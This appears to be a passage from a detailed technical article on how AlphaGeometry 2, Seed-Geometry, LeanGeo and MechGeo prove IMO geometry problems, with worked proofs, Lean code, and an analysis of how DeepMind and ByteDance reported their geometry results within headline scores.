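A complete solution therefore has to show that the two turns go the same way whenever I is the incentre. It is enough to show that I and A lie on opposite sides of the line KL, and that X comes before Y on the way from B to C. Both facts follow from the triangle inequality. Let h be the height of A above BC and r the radius of the incircle. Two formulas for the area of the triangle give

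h · BC = r · (AB + BC + AC)

Since AB + AC is greater than BC, it follows that 2r is less than h. I is therefore less than half as high above BC as A is, which puts it below the line KL. For X and Y, the fractions BY/AB and CX/AC both equal 2r/h, so

BY + CX = 2 · BC · (AB + AC) / (AB + BC + AC)

This is greater than BC, so the segments BY and CX overlap, and X comes before Y.

That takes a few lines of school mathematics, and many readers would assume the arrangement from the figure. But the engine's equation doesn't contain it, and Chervonyi and colleagues don't discuss it in their outline.

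The argument does not use the condition AB < AC < BC, and the theorem is true without it. For example, in a triangle with AB = BC = 5 and AC = 6, the two angles are 108.4° and 71.6°, which sum to 180°. But the condition does keep AlphaGeometry 2's extra point E distinct from K. E always lies on the line KL, at a distance of AB/2 from L, while K is at a distance of BC/2. If AB < BC, E falls strictly between L and K. If AB = BC, E and K coincide, and a step that uses the direction of the line EK is no longer valid. A translator can keep the condition by imposing it on the drawing, since AlphaGeometry 2's drawing program accepts inequalities as well as equations.

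Leaving out the words "other than C" would be a more serious error. The line AC is tangent to the incircle, so X could then be C, and the claim is false in that case. A translator can rule this out by defining X as the intersection of BC with the other tangent parallel to AC, which touches the incircle directly opposite the point where AC does.

### Problem 2 from 2025

In this problem, a smaller circle with centre M and a larger circle with centre N cross at A and B. The line MN meets the smaller circle at C and the larger circle at D, with C, M, N and D in that order. P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the smaller circle again at E and the larger circle again at F. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. The task is to prove that the line through H parallel to AP is tangent to the circle through B, E and F.

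*Seed-Prover* reports that Seed-Geometry took 2 seconds to solve Problem 2 after receiving the human-provided formulation. ByteDance Seed links to a Lean file for each of the other four problems that its systems eventually solved, but to a PDF for Problem 2. The project's index labels that PDF "NL", for natural language.

The theorem has a short proof by hand that requires no knowledge of Seed-Geometry and is not a transcript of the program's proof. It adds one point, Q, so that AMQN is a parallelogram.

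1. M and P are each equally far from A and C, so the line PM bisects the angle CMA. In the same way, PN bisects the angle AND. P is therefore the excentre of triangle AMN opposite A, and AP bisects the angle MAN.
2. Since MA = ME, the angles MEA and MAE are equal, and MAE equals EAN by the first step. ME is therefore parallel to AN, which puts E on the line MQ. Similarly, F is on the line NQ.
3. MQ is as long as the larger radius and ME is the smaller radius, so QE is the difference between the radii. NQ is as long as the smaller radius and NF is the larger one, so QF is the same difference.
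4. Triangles BEF and BMN are similar, by the theorem that an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at the edge. The directed angle from BE to BF therefore equals the one from BM to BN, which in turn equals the one from QE to QF. So Q lies on the circle through B, E and F.
5. Since QE = QF, the tangent to that circle at Q is parallel to EF, and so to AP.
6. Turn triangle AMN by 180° about the midpoint of MN. A goes to Q, and the outer bisector PN becomes the outer bisector at M of triangle QMN. MH is perpendicular to PN, so it is the inner bisector at M. By the same argument, NH is the inner bisector at N.
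7. H is therefore the incentre of QMN, and QH bisects the angle at Q. This makes it parallel to AP, so QH is both the line in the problem and the tangent at Q.

Readers can test the proof with M = (0, 0), N = (14, 0) and A = (5, 12), which give radii of 13 and 15. Then P is at (8, −12), H is at (8, −4) and Q is at (9, −12). The circle through B, E and F has its centre at (7, −12.25). The radius to Q has slope 1/8 and the line QH has slope −8, so they are perpendicular.

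To write this problem in an engine's language, a translator may have to restate the goal, "is tangent to", in terms of lengths or angles, which can be done in more than one way. One option is to construct the circle's centre O and the foot T of the perpendicular from O to the line through H, then ask for a proof that OT = OB. *Seed-Prover* doesn't include the formulation that Seed-Geometry received.

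A line through the centre of a circle meets it twice, so a careless translation might allow the wrong C or the wrong D. With the coordinates above, the conclusion still holds for all four combinations. If C is at (13, 0) instead of (−13, 0), for example, H moves to (21, −10.5) and the line through it still touches the new circle at Q. The condition that one circle is larger matters, because with equal circles E, F and B coincide and do not determine a circle.

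AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem too. The journal version of Chervonyi and colleagues' paper reports that they used a fully automated version of the system at the 2025 contest. It translates the problem and draws the figure itself, and it took 20 seconds to solve the problem from the natural-language text. That is slower than Seed-Geometry's 2 seconds, but it includes a step that people performed for Seed-Geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues don't mention any grading of this solution.

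### Errors in translation

The automated system uses a language model, Gemini, to translate problems into the AlphaGeometry language. Chervonyi and colleagues first translated several dozen problems by hand and put them in the prompt as examples. Gemini then produces five translations of a new problem, and another call to Gemini combines them into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express, with almost no mistakes on the easier ones. Producing five translations helps against random errors, but much less if Gemini misreads the problem in the same way every time.

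The remaining 11 problems, a quarter of the total, show why both companies still relied on people for the contests they entered with these engines. The kind of error matters most for trust. A mistake that makes the theorem false usually causes a visible failure, because a sound engine can't derive the goal, and often no drawing satisfies both the given facts and the goal. An added assumption is harder to notice, because the engine may then return a valid proof of an easier theorem.

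Even a faithful translation can leave the reader a step to complete. Problem 3 from 2014 asks for a proof that the line BD is tangent to the circle through T, S and H. AlphaGeometry 2 proved that OH is perpendicular to BD, where O is the centre of that circle. The remaining step takes one line. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that the tangency follows from this result and the fact, given in the problem, that H is on BD.

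Problem 4 from 2009 asks for all possible values of an angle, and there are two, 60° and 90°. According to *Seed-Prover*, this is one of five problems that DeepMind's benchmark splits in two. If each half covers one of the values, two successful runs show what the angle is in two kinds of figure. They don't rule out a third value, which a full answer to the contest question must do. The benchmark also splits Problem 5 from 2004, an if-and-only-if statement. If each half of that problem covers one direction, proving both halves proves the whole statement.

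Translation is a risk in Lean too, and errors can enter before it begins. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* is a collection of IMO problems stated in Lean. The official IMO site distributes the problems only as PDFs, so the English text beside the Lean statements often comes from other copies. The maintainers warn of these copies, "Frequently these contradict each other!" A Lean statement can still be right when the English beside it is wrong, but anyone who translates from a faulty copy will formalize a different problem.

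Such errors have appeared in published Lean benchmarks. MechGeo's developers report that they refuted two statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems written in Lean, then repaired and proved both. The contest theorems are true, so a refutation means the formal statement didn't match the problem.

Lean users have an advantage here because a Lean prover can try to prove a statement's negation as well as the statement itself. LooKeng, ByteDance's software for working with Lean, can generate the negation automatically, and AlphaProof also searches for both proofs and disproofs. A symbolic engine that fails to derive its goal reports only the failure, which could mean that the translation is false, the rules are too weak or the proof needs another auxiliary point. Neither approach catches an unwanted extra assumption, because the easier theorem is true and can't be refuted.

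Many IMO problems ask contestants to determine a number or a set, and when such a problem is translated into Lean, the formal theorem must include that answer. For these problems in 2025, ByteDance used another of its models, Seed1.6-Thinking, to generate candidate answers before the experts wrote the formal statements. The two contest geometry problems did not need this step because both ask only for a proof.

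### The graders and what they certified

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded DeepMind's 2024 solutions under the IMO's scoring rules. Gowers won a Fields Medal and an IMO gold medal. Myers won two IMO gold medals and chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. Chervonyi and colleagues report that Myers gave the solution to Problem 4 the full seven points.

ByteDance took part in 2025 by official invitation and had to submit its proofs by 18 July. Five days later, ByteDance Seed announced that the IMO had certified scores of 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0 for the six problems, and that the company had confirmed the total with the IMO committee before publishing it. ByteDance thanked the committee for its help with the grading but didn't name the people who graded Problem 2.

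A grader who awards seven points, the mark for a complete written solution, has checked more than an engine does. The grader compares the solution with the original problem, so would probably have noticed if the translation had changed the theorem. The grader can also judge whether the arrangement of the points needs an argument, as it does in the 2024 problem, or is clear enough from the statement and the figure. A Lean kernel does neither, but it is far less likely than a person to accept a gap in the reasoning.

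The mark applies to the text the grader read. If someone expanded or repaired an engine certificate while turning it into a readable solution, the mark would cover the improved version. The mark also wouldn't show that the engine had derived every fact correctly. A grader who sees that a step is true and can immediately supply the reason may accept it even if the engine reached it through a faulty rule.

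Two full marks are also weak evidence about how often an engine produces a bad proof. If an engine produced a bad proof for one problem in five, and errors on different problems were independent, it would still get two problems right 64% of the time. With one bad proof in 25, the rate that Duan and colleagues' correction implies for the first AlphaGeometry's announced solutions, it would get both right about 92% of the time. And the two contest proofs came from different engines, so each engine has only one graded contest proof.

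## Why was geometry left outside Lean, and can such proofs be checked there now?

ByteDance built a separate geometry program because of what *Seed-Prover* calls the "lack of sufficient geometry support in Lean". This could mean a gap in Lean's language, its library, or the programs that search for proofs in it. Only a gap in the language would have ruled out a Lean proof altogether, because the others can be filled with more work.

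Lean's language was expressive enough for olympiad geometry. Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users maintain, already had angles with a direction. Google, whose benchmark states IMO problems in Lean, describes several ways to write down the Euclidean plane and illustrates one with a Mathlib lemma on the sum of the directed angles in a triangle. Mathlib counts these angles modulo 360°, while the geometry engines count them modulo 180°, but converting between the two is easy because angles agree modulo 180° exactly when their doubles agree modulo 360°.

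In August 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that geometric results in Lean were still scarce. They said the geometry in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, was algebraic and offered little support for the reasoning from figures that olympiad solutions use. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers recalls that before the 2024 contest he wrote Lean statements for all the shortlisted problems except the geometry ones.

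The search programs were weaker still, and most stayed weak into 2026. *MechGeo* quotes the leaderboard for the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two specialised Lean provers had solved none, Aristotle one, and LEAP, the system that came with the benchmark, two.

ByteDance's complaint was therefore a fair description of the tools it had in 2025. It also had little to gain at the contest from building better ones, since Seed-Geometry needed only 2 seconds for the geometry problem and a Lean proof would have earned no extra points. But geometry is not inherently unsuitable for a proof assistant, and people had connected the two long before.

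### Why short arguments get long

Textbook proofs often show that two triangles are similar by matching two angles. In Lean, the same step also requires proving that both are triangles, which can take longer than the rest of the argument.

For example, let ABC be a triangle with a right angle at A, and let D be the foot of the perpendicular from A to BC. Triangles DBA and ABC are similar because they share the angle at B and each has a right angle. Song and colleagues use this example as a warning in their instructions for language models. A model that simply asserts that D, B and A form a triangle has made a mistake, because it hasn't ruled out D = B. The corrected version runs as follows:

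1. The angles of ABC add up to 180° and the one at A is 90°, so the angle at B is less than 90°.
2. The angle at C is less than 90° for the same reason.
3. D therefore lies strictly between B and C.
4. So D is not B, and D, B and A form a triangle.

This takes eleven short lines of code, which don't yet prove the similarity. An engine would check against the drawing that D and B are different points, then continue the proof.

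Leaving out such a condition doesn't always cause an error message, because Lean's functions return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics gives none. Division by zero gives 0, and Myers warns that angles involving a zero vector have default values too. Lean computes an ordinary angle from a fraction with the lengths of its two sides in the denominator. If one side has length zero, the fraction is 0 and the angle is 90°. A theorem about the angle ABC therefore still has a definite meaning when B = C, though not the one its author intended.

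### Certificates from outside programs

A proof assistant can use an outside program to search for a proof, as long as the program returns something the assistant can check. This works well for geometry because so many geometric facts can be written as polynomial equations.

Suppose the given facts are p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 and the goal is q = 0. If a program finds polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ

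then the goal follows, because the right-hand side is zero whenever the given facts hold. The multipliers c₁, …, cₙ are called cofactors, and they are the certificate.

The theorem that the altitudes of a triangle meet in one point has a very small certificate. Let p₁ = 0 be the equation for BH perpendicular to AC, p₂ = 0 the one for CH perpendicular to AB, and q = 0 the one for AH perpendicular to BC. The cofactors are −1 and −1, so q = −p₁ − p₂. Here is the complete proof in Lean, with two coordinates for each point:

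```
example (a₁ a₂ b₁ b₂ c₁ c₂ h₁ h₂ : ℝ)
    (p₁ : (h₁ - b₁) * (c₁ - a₁) + (h₂ - b₂) * (c₂ - a₂) = 0)
    (p₂ : (h₁ - c₁) * (a₁ - b₁) + (h₂ - c₂) * (a₂ - b₂) = 0) :
    (h₁ - a₁) * (b₁ - c₁) + (h₂ - a₂) * (b₂ - c₂) = 0 := by
  linear_combination -p₁ - p₂
```

The last line contains the certificate. Lean multiplies everything out and confirms that the two sides match. The algebraic proof doesn't need the two auxiliary points that DDAR used to prove this theorem. It also has no side conditions, because the identity holds for any eight numbers. For example, if A = (1, 2), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), the identity still holds when H = (2, 1), which is not the orthocenter and gives p₁ = 4, p₂ = 0 and q = −4.

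Most theorems about collapsible figures need a slightly different identity. An earlier example had E on the line AC and BE perpendicular to AC, and concluded that BE is perpendicular to CE. This fails if A = C. To see how the algebra handles the exception, write u, w and n for the arrows from B to E, from C to E and from A to C. The dot product u · w = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ is zero when two arrows are perpendicular, and the cross product u × w = u₁w₂ − u₂w₁ is zero when they are parallel. For any three arrows,

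(n · n)(u · w) = (w · n)(u · n) + (u × n)(w × n)

The given facts are u · n = 0 and w × n = 0, so the right-hand side of the identity is zero. The goal is u · w = 0, but the left-hand side also has the factor n · n, the square of the length AC. Cancelling that factor in Lean requires a proof that A and C are different points, a side condition that an engine would take from its drawing.

These identities are easy to find by hand, but for an olympiad problem the cofactors can have dozens of terms. Methods such as Gröbner bases find them by producing many intermediate polynomials, which may be far longer than those in the problem. Checking the cofactors takes only multiplication and addition. If a bug in the algebra program produces the wrong cofactors, the two sides of the identity don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

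Most of the early work used Coq, recently renamed Rocq. According to *MechGeo*, Julien Narboux formalized the area method there in 2004, and Génevaux, Narboux and Schreck did the same for a simple version of Wu's method in 2011. The area method suits a proof assistant because it removes constructed points using a small number of replacement rules. Once someone has proved a rule, it can be applied like any other theorem. Also in 2011, Grégoire, Pottier and Théry published a paper on proof certificates for algebra and their use in geometry, and *MechGeo* still uses 22 classical theorems associated with it as a test set. The technique was therefore 13 years old when AlphaGeometry 2 solved its contest problem, but Lean lacked a good implementation of it for olympiad geometry.

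### LeanGeo's theorem library

LeanGeo, which Song and colleagues released a month after the 2025 contest, takes the opposite approach and gives Lean a library of geometry. It starts from System E, a modern set of axioms for Euclid's style of proof. An earlier Lean project, LeanEuclid, used the same axioms but covered only the first book of the *Elements*. LeanGeo adds 52 definitions, such as midpoint and circumcentre, and 260 theorems with handwritten proofs, from basic facts about triangles to Menelaus's theorem.

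A LeanGeo proof can cite these theorems by name, so it reads much more like a contestant's solution. For example, in the proof of an IMO problem from 2000, one block proves that a point T is the midpoint of AB by applying the tangent-secant theorem to each of two circles. The problem's statement has to specify arrangements that a reader would take from the figure, such as M lying between C and D.

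Song and colleagues tested six language models on 122 problems, including 43 from the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 27% in four attempts, but even with a usable library, none of these 2025 models solved any of the 62 olympiad-level problems. Song and colleagues themselves supplied proofs for 43 of the 122 problems, only two of which were from the IMO.

LeanGeo's proofs also require more trust than ordinary Lean proofs, because they use cvc5, an outside program called an SMT solver, to fill in facts that a human author would treat as obvious. LeanGeo sends cvc5 the known facts, the axioms and the negation of the goal, and accepts the goal if cvc5 reports that these can't all be true together.

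To remove cvc5 from the trusted base, Lean would have to rebuild each cvc5 result as a proof that the kernel can check. The connecting software, LeanSMT, can do this in general, but Song and colleagues had trouble with it after adding a faster way of storing the axioms. Their paper describes end-to-end soundness as work still to be done, and they still ask for help with rebuilding the proofs in LeanGeo's README. For now, LeanGeo accepts cvc5's results without this kernel check.

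Besides the axioms of System E, LeanGeo assumes nine more, including the three standard tests for similar triangles and the formulas for sine and cosine in a right-angled triangle. Few people would doubt these familiar facts from school mathematics, but Lean doesn't prove them, so a LeanGeo proof isn't kernel-checked in the strict sense even if cvc5 made no mistakes. An experimental version defines points and lines with complex numbers so that the System E axioms become theorems to prove, but the README lists those proofs as missing too.

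For checking proofs, this is still considerably better than a symbolic engine. The rules are stated as theorems with all their conditions, and most of them have proofs. A geometer could read the remaining assumptions in an afternoon.

### How MechGeo combines geometry and algebra

MechGeo, from August 2026, needs neither an SMT solver nor extra axioms. It uses Mathlib's own definitions and works in five stages:

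1. A language model writes the problem in a small geometry language, and a program with fixed rules translates this into Lean.
2. An AI agent called GeoProver, which sees only the Lean statement, plans a proof with auxiliary points and intermediate lemmas.
3. For steps that suit algebra, a tactic called `to_poly` rewrites geometric facts as polynomial equations and inequalities. Every rewriting rule is a Lean theorem that the two forms are equivalent, so the translation can't quietly change the problem.
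4. If Lean's own tactics can't finish the step, GeoProver asks one of two algebra programs, Singular or SymPy, for cofactors, and Lean checks the resulting identity.
5. A separate verifier confirms that the proof is of the original statement, has no gaps and uses only permitted axioms.

GeoProver also tries to refute each statement, usually by finding coordinates that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. Lean checks these counterexamples too.

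The planning keeps the algebra small. Problem 1 from the 2008 IMO starts with an acute triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H. The circle through H centred at the midpoint of BC cuts the line BC at two points, and the corresponding circles for the other two sides give four more. The task is to prove that all six points lie on one circle. Without planning, translating the problem directly into algebra gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns.

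GeoProver split the problem up. Let O be the centre of the circle through A, B and C, let M be the midpoint of BC, and let A₁ be one of the two points on BC. OM is perpendicular to BC, so Pythagoras gives OA₁² = OM² + MA₁². A₁ and H are on the same circle around M, so MA₁ = MH, and therefore OA₁² = OM² + MH². This step involves only three equations in ten unknowns, and the same argument works for the other five points. What remains is to show that OM² + MH² is the same for all three sides. With O as the origin and R as the radius of the circle through A, B and C, each sum equals

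2R² + A · B + B · C + C · A

which treats the three corners alike.

#### Results and costs

The developers tested MechGeo on 43 older IMO geometry problems. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the statements, and GeoProver, run with GPT-5.6 Sol, proved 28 of them within two hours each and another in 2 hours and 6 minutes. It refuted the remaining 14. Experts repaired those statements, and GeoProver then proved them all. Problem 2 from the 2026 contest, whose statement needed no repair, brings the total proved to 44.

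The 14 refuted statements were mistranslations of the original problems. One was the statement generated for Problem 2 from 2007. The problem gives a parallelogram ABCD and a line through A that meets DC at F, and asks for a proof that the line bisects angle DAB. The generated statement allowed the parallelogram to have zero area. GeoProver refuted it by placing D, A, F and B on one line in that order, C at the same point as B, and E at a point off the line that satisfied the remaining conditions. Angle DAF is then 180° and angle FAB is 0°, so the line doesn't bisect angle DAB. Human readers easily miss such cases. Three experts judged 157 of 200 MechGeo statements faithful to the original problems, and GeoProver refuted 22 of those 157.

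Much of the improvement over earlier systems comes from the algebra. Using a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GeoProver proved 73 of 231 test statements. Without the outside algebra programs it proved 29, and with the verified translation into polynomials also removed, it proved 19. But the choice of language model matters at least as much, since GPT-5.6 Sol proved 175 of the same statements. ByteDance had no model of that strength in July 2025, so MechGeo's success doesn't show that the company could have produced a Lean proof at the contest.

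#### A Lean proof from start to finish

The developers print their full proof of the 2026 problem, which is 569 lines long and took GeoProver about 82 minutes to write. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, so Lean's kernel has checked it.

In the problem, two points K and L lie inside a triangle ABC, and three pairs of angles are given as equal. The task is to prove that the centre of the circle through A, K and L is equally far from the midpoints of AB and AC.

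About a third of the file, some 190 lines, proves that the two angles in each pair turn in the same direction. This follows from the conditions on where K and L lie, but it takes many small steps about which side of a line a point is on. Once the directions match, an equality between two angles becomes a polynomial equation. If the arrows along the sides of the first angle are u and v, and those of the second are s and t, the equation is

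(u × v)(s · t) = (u · v)(s × t)

That is what it means for two directed angles to be equal modulo 180°. The Lean proof takes 190 lines to reach the point where a symbolic engine would start. Someone translating the problem for AlphaGeometry 2 would look at the figure, see which way each angle turns, and enter three `eqangle` statements as given facts.

The algebra comes next. The proof moves the triangle so that A is at the origin, B at (b, 0) and C at (u, v), with K at (x, y), where u and v are now just two numbers. It then shows that a certain polynomial F is zero by means of an identity of the form

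v((x − b)² + y²) · F = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃ + c₄g₄

where g₁ to g₄ are already known to be zero. The four cofactors have 45 terms between them, and the longest has 22. Nobody would guess these, but Lean only has to multiply them out. The factor in front of F is the price of excluding collapsed figures. It is zero only if v = 0, which would make the triangle flat, or if K = B. The problem rules out both, so F = 0, and the conclusion follows after a little more algebra.

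#### Are the two contest problems among the 44?

*MechGeo* doesn't name its 43 older problems, so the paper alone doesn't show whether they include Problem 4 from 2024 or Problem 2 from 2025. LeanGeo's benchmark also has 43 IMO problems, which its developers describe as all the geometry problems since 2000, and MechGeo takes its 77 easier problems from that benchmark. The two sets of 43 are therefore likely the same, in which case the 2024 problem should be included. The 2025 problem is less certain because LeanGeo appeared only a month after that contest. MechGeo's developers have put their Lean files in a public repository, MechGeoBench, where anyone can check.

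### From a proved theorem to a checked certificate

Even if both problems are there, GeoProver's proofs don't verify the earlier ones, because GeoProver starts from the statement alone and finds its own argument. A Lean proof of the 2024 theorem would confirm that the theorem is true, but not that AlphaGeometry 2's steps were valid. Likewise, a Lean proof of Problem 1 from 2020 could not repair the faulty ninth step in AlphaGeometry's proof.

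Checking an engine's own proof in Lean requires translating its certificate line by line. Each rule has to become a Lean theorem, and each auxiliary point needs a proof that it exists. The algebraic steps are the easiest part, because Lean can redo each sum using doubled angles if the certificate records the whole-number multipliers.

Facts that the engine read off a drawing need real proofs, though some of these turn out to be short. In the altitude problem with the feet E and F, the engine sees that triangles AEF and ABC run in opposite directions. To prove this, note that E is at a distance of AB · cos A from A along the line AC, and F is at a distance of AC · cos A along AB, where a negative distance means that the foot is beyond A. The two sides have swapped places, so

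signed area of AEF = −cos² A · (signed area of ABC)

The minus sign gives the opposite direction for every triangle, acute or obtuse, except when the angle at A is a right angle and cos A = 0. In the first drawing, cos² A is 1/65 and the corresponding number for ABC is 8, so the result is −8/65, which agrees with the value of about −0.12 computed earlier.

A faithful translation could also lack steps that Lean needs but the engine didn't. A natural Lean statement of the 2024 problem would say that two ordinary angles add up to 180°. Lean would accept the translated steps but report that the goal was still open until someone added a proof that the two angles turn the same way.

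MechGeo suggests an easier check. Each line of a certificate is a small theorem, with the facts it cites as assumptions, so GeoProver could try to prove or refute the lines one at a time. It should produce a kernel-checked proof of a sound step. For the ninth step of the 2020 proof, it should find coordinates in which M, N and E are not on one line and the conclusion fails. A refutation wouldn't always mean the step is bad, because the certificate may have left out a condition such as two points being distinct, but it would show a geometer which step to examine.

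Chervonyi and colleagues have published code for AlphaGeometry 2, which is a starting point for anyone who wants to try this. It would be harder for Seed-Geometry because ByteDance released its contest solution in ordinary language. A translator would have to formalize that text first, and Lean would then check the translator's reading of the proof.

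## How were the geometry results presented in the headline scores?

Google DeepMind and ByteDance each announced a single score, in which seven points for a geometry proof counted the same as seven for a Lean proof. Both companies also published enough detail for a careful reader to tell which points came from geometry and which from Lean. They described the checking differently, and ByteDance made a claim about reliability that can't apply to its geometry proof.

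### Google DeepMind's 28 points

Google DeepMind reported that "our combined AI system" scored 28 of the 42 points in the 2024 contest. According to the same post, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Every solution earned full marks, so AlphaProof contributed 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 contributed seven.

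Google DeepMind praised formal verification only in the part of the post about AlphaProof. It wrote that formal languages have the "critical advantage" that proofs "can be formally verified for correctness", whereas models that reason in ordinary language can hallucinate steps that look plausible but are wrong. The part about AlphaGeometry 2 describes its training data, faster engine and shared search but contains no claim about verification, so the company never said that Lean had checked the geometry proof.

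A hurried reader could still get that impression. Earlier in the post, Google DeepMind says that people translated the problems into "formal mathematical language", which covers both Lean and the AlphaGeometry language. Both are formal in that a program can read them, but the post doesn't explain that AlphaGeometry 2 relies on its own engine, rather than a separate checker, to check its proofs.

The later scientific paper on AlphaProof is clearer. In the abstract of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first report that their system solved three of the five non-geometry problems. They then add AlphaGeometry 2 and give the combined result as equivalent to a silver medal, so readers first see how AlphaProof did on the problems it could have solved. Chervonyi and colleagues are similarly careful, describing AlphaGeometry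 2 as "part of the system" that reached the silver-medal standard.

### ByteDance's 30 points, and later "5 out of 6"

In the title of its announcement, ByteDance credits the silver-medal score to Seed Prover, its Lean system. The summary also lists Problem 2 among the problems that Seed Prover solved. ByteDance mentions only in the notes on individual problems that a "Seed Geometry subsystem" generated and verified the proof for Problem 2.

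ByteDance Seed also wrote that Seed Prover is built on Lean and combines ordinary reasoning with formal code, "ensuring that the proof process is 100% reliable". On its own website, ByteDance Seed (2025) described this as a guarantee of "absolute reliability". Both versions link to Lean files for Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 and to a PDF for Problem 2. The website introduces all five as "the formalized proof searched by Seed Prover", but Lean's kernel cannot check a PDF.

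The claim of reliability rests on Lean, so it can cover only the four problems with Lean files. ByteDance finished one of those, Problem 1, after the deadline. Of the four complete solutions behind the certified score, Lean had therefore checked three. (Even for those three, "100%" is too strong, because people translated the statements by hand and Lean's kernel has had bugs of its own.)

ByteDance described its score as officially certified, a sensitive claim that summer. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader at the contest complained that AI companies' claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that asking one or two graders to look at some solutions is very different from submitting them through channels that the contest's leadership has endorsed. The complaint came the day before ByteDance's announcement, so it can't have been about that announcement,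 and ByteDance had confirmed its score with the IMO committee.

*Seed-Prover*, the paper that followed, describes the same result carefully in some places and carelessly in others. The abstract reports using two systems and fully proving five of the six problems. The list of contributions credits only Seed-Prover, which "proves 5 out of 6 problems in IMO 2025". A table of results on "formal math tasks" also uses only Seed-Prover's name, giving 4/6 for the contest and 5/6 afterwards. The table notes the method behind a rival's 5/6, which it marks as "Natural language", but has no such note about geometry. The conclusion calls both ByteDance systems "formal reasoning frameworks".

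ByteDance's developers credit AlphaProof with three problems from the 2024 contest, which leaves out geometry, but credit Seed-Prover with five from 2025, which includes it. Without geometry, AlphaProof solved three problems, and Seed-Prover solved three by the deadline and four with extra time. With geometry, AlphaProof's total is four, and Seed-Prover's is four by the deadline and five with extra time. ByteDance did make progress, but comparing three with five overstates it.

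#### The 78.1% on past problems

ByteDance also tested Seed-Prover on 155 past IMO problems, of which it proved 121, or 78.1%. This figure needs no correction for geometry because none of the 121 proofs were for geometry problems. The developers report that Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 algebra problems, 42 of 55 number theory problems and 7 of 14 combinatorics problems. This breakdown omits one of the 155 problems but accounts for all 121 proofs, so Seed-Prover didn't prove the missing problem.

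The developers say this 78.1% rate shows that the 2025 result "reflects consistent capability on IMO problems across all years". A like-for-like comparison requires removing the geometry problem from the 2025 result, which leaves three of five problems solved (60%) at the deadline and four of five (80%) with extra time. The developers' claim is reasonable if the extra time counts, since 80% is close to 78.1%.

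The mix of problems also raised Seed-Prover's average. More than half of the past problems were algebra, its best subject, and fewer than a tenth were combinatorics, its worst. If the three subjects had equal weight, the average would be about 70%.

### The scores without geometry

The table shows how removing the seven geometry points changes each total. The medal boundaries come from the IMO's *Results* page, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024) and *IMO 2025 results* (2025) list the same boundaries.

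| Result | With geometry | Without geometry | Boundaries for gold, silver and bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 (silver) | 21 (bronze) | 29, 22, 16 |
| ByteDance, 2025, certified | 30 (silver) | 23 (bronze) | 35, 28, 19 |
| ByteDance, 2025, with the late Problem 1 | 35 (gold) | 28 (silver) | 35, 28, 19 |

In every row, the result would drop by one medal without the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's total was one point short of gold, and without geometry it would have been one point short of silver. The last row is hypothetical because it assumes graders would have given full marks to a proof that ByteDance finished too late to submit.

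ByteDance's 23 points also include two for Problem 1, where Seed-Prover had found the right construction by the deadline but not a complete proof. Each company therefore earned 21 points from complete Lean proofs of three problems.

The lower medals in the table are not a fair measure of these systems, because the boundaries apply to students who could score points on all six problems, and most people's results look worse without one of their best problems. In 2024 all six members of the United Kingdom's team scored seven points on the geometry problem, and they won two gold medals, three silvers and a bronze. Without those points, and with the same boundaries, each member would have dropped exactly one level, as Google DeepMind does, leaving the team with two silvers, three bronzes and one member without a medal.

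Comparing shares of the available points is fairer. AlphaProof earned 60% of the 35 points for the five non-geometry problems, while the combined system earned 67% of all 42. For ByteDance's certified score, the shares are 66% and 71%. By this measure, geometry helped both companies a little.

Geometry could have counted for more in another year. The IMO set 45 geometry problems in the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024, or 1.8 per contest, but only one in 2024 and one in 2025. In a year with two, a geometry engine could contribute up to 14 points. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, says more generally that the exam's content varies so much that comparing AI systems exactly across years is essentially impossible.

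### What 42 and 43 out of 50 count

The companies also published totals for geometry alone. These don't mix two kinds of checking, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years. Chervonyi and colleagues later put the rate at 84%, or 42 of the 50 problems in a set they call IMO-AG-50. Those 50 come from 45 contest problems, five of which the developers split in two for translation.

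*Seed-Prover* lists the five split problems and recombines the halves of each in its own table. AlphaGeometry 2 solved both halves of all five, so its 42 out of 50 becomes 37 out of 45, or 82%. ByteDance reports 43 out of 50 for Seed-Geometry under DeepMind's counting method. Seed-Geometry solved four of the split problems completely but not the fifth, Problem 4 from 2009. Its 43 therefore corresponds to 38 whole problems if it solved one half of the 2009 problem, or 39 if it solved neither, which is slightly ahead of AlphaGeometry 2 in both cases.

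Problem 1 from 2006, one of the problems behind that lead, concerns a triangle ABC with incentre I and a point P inside it that satisfies a condition on four angles. The task is to prove that AP is at least as long as AI, with equality only when P is I. ByteDance marks the problem as solved by Seed-Geometry and unsolved by AlphaGeometry 2, whose language can't express inequalities. *Seed-Prover* doesn't explain how Seed-Geometry's language expresses this one.

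A person could have split the proof between the engine and the reader:

1. The condition on the angles implies that B, C, I and P lie on one circle. This is a typical task for a geometry engine.
2. The centre M of that circle lies on the line AI, beyond I, so AM = AI + IM.
3. By the triangle inequality, AP + PM is at least AM.
4. PM and IM are both radii of the circle, so they are equal. Removing them from both sides leaves AP at least as long as AI.

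If the engine proved only that the four points lie on a circle, ByteDance counted a problem as solved without the engine completing the last part. That part is short, and a human translator might well consider it routine. But without this problem, Seed-Geometry and AlphaGeometry 2 would be tied at 42.

#### The shortlist problems

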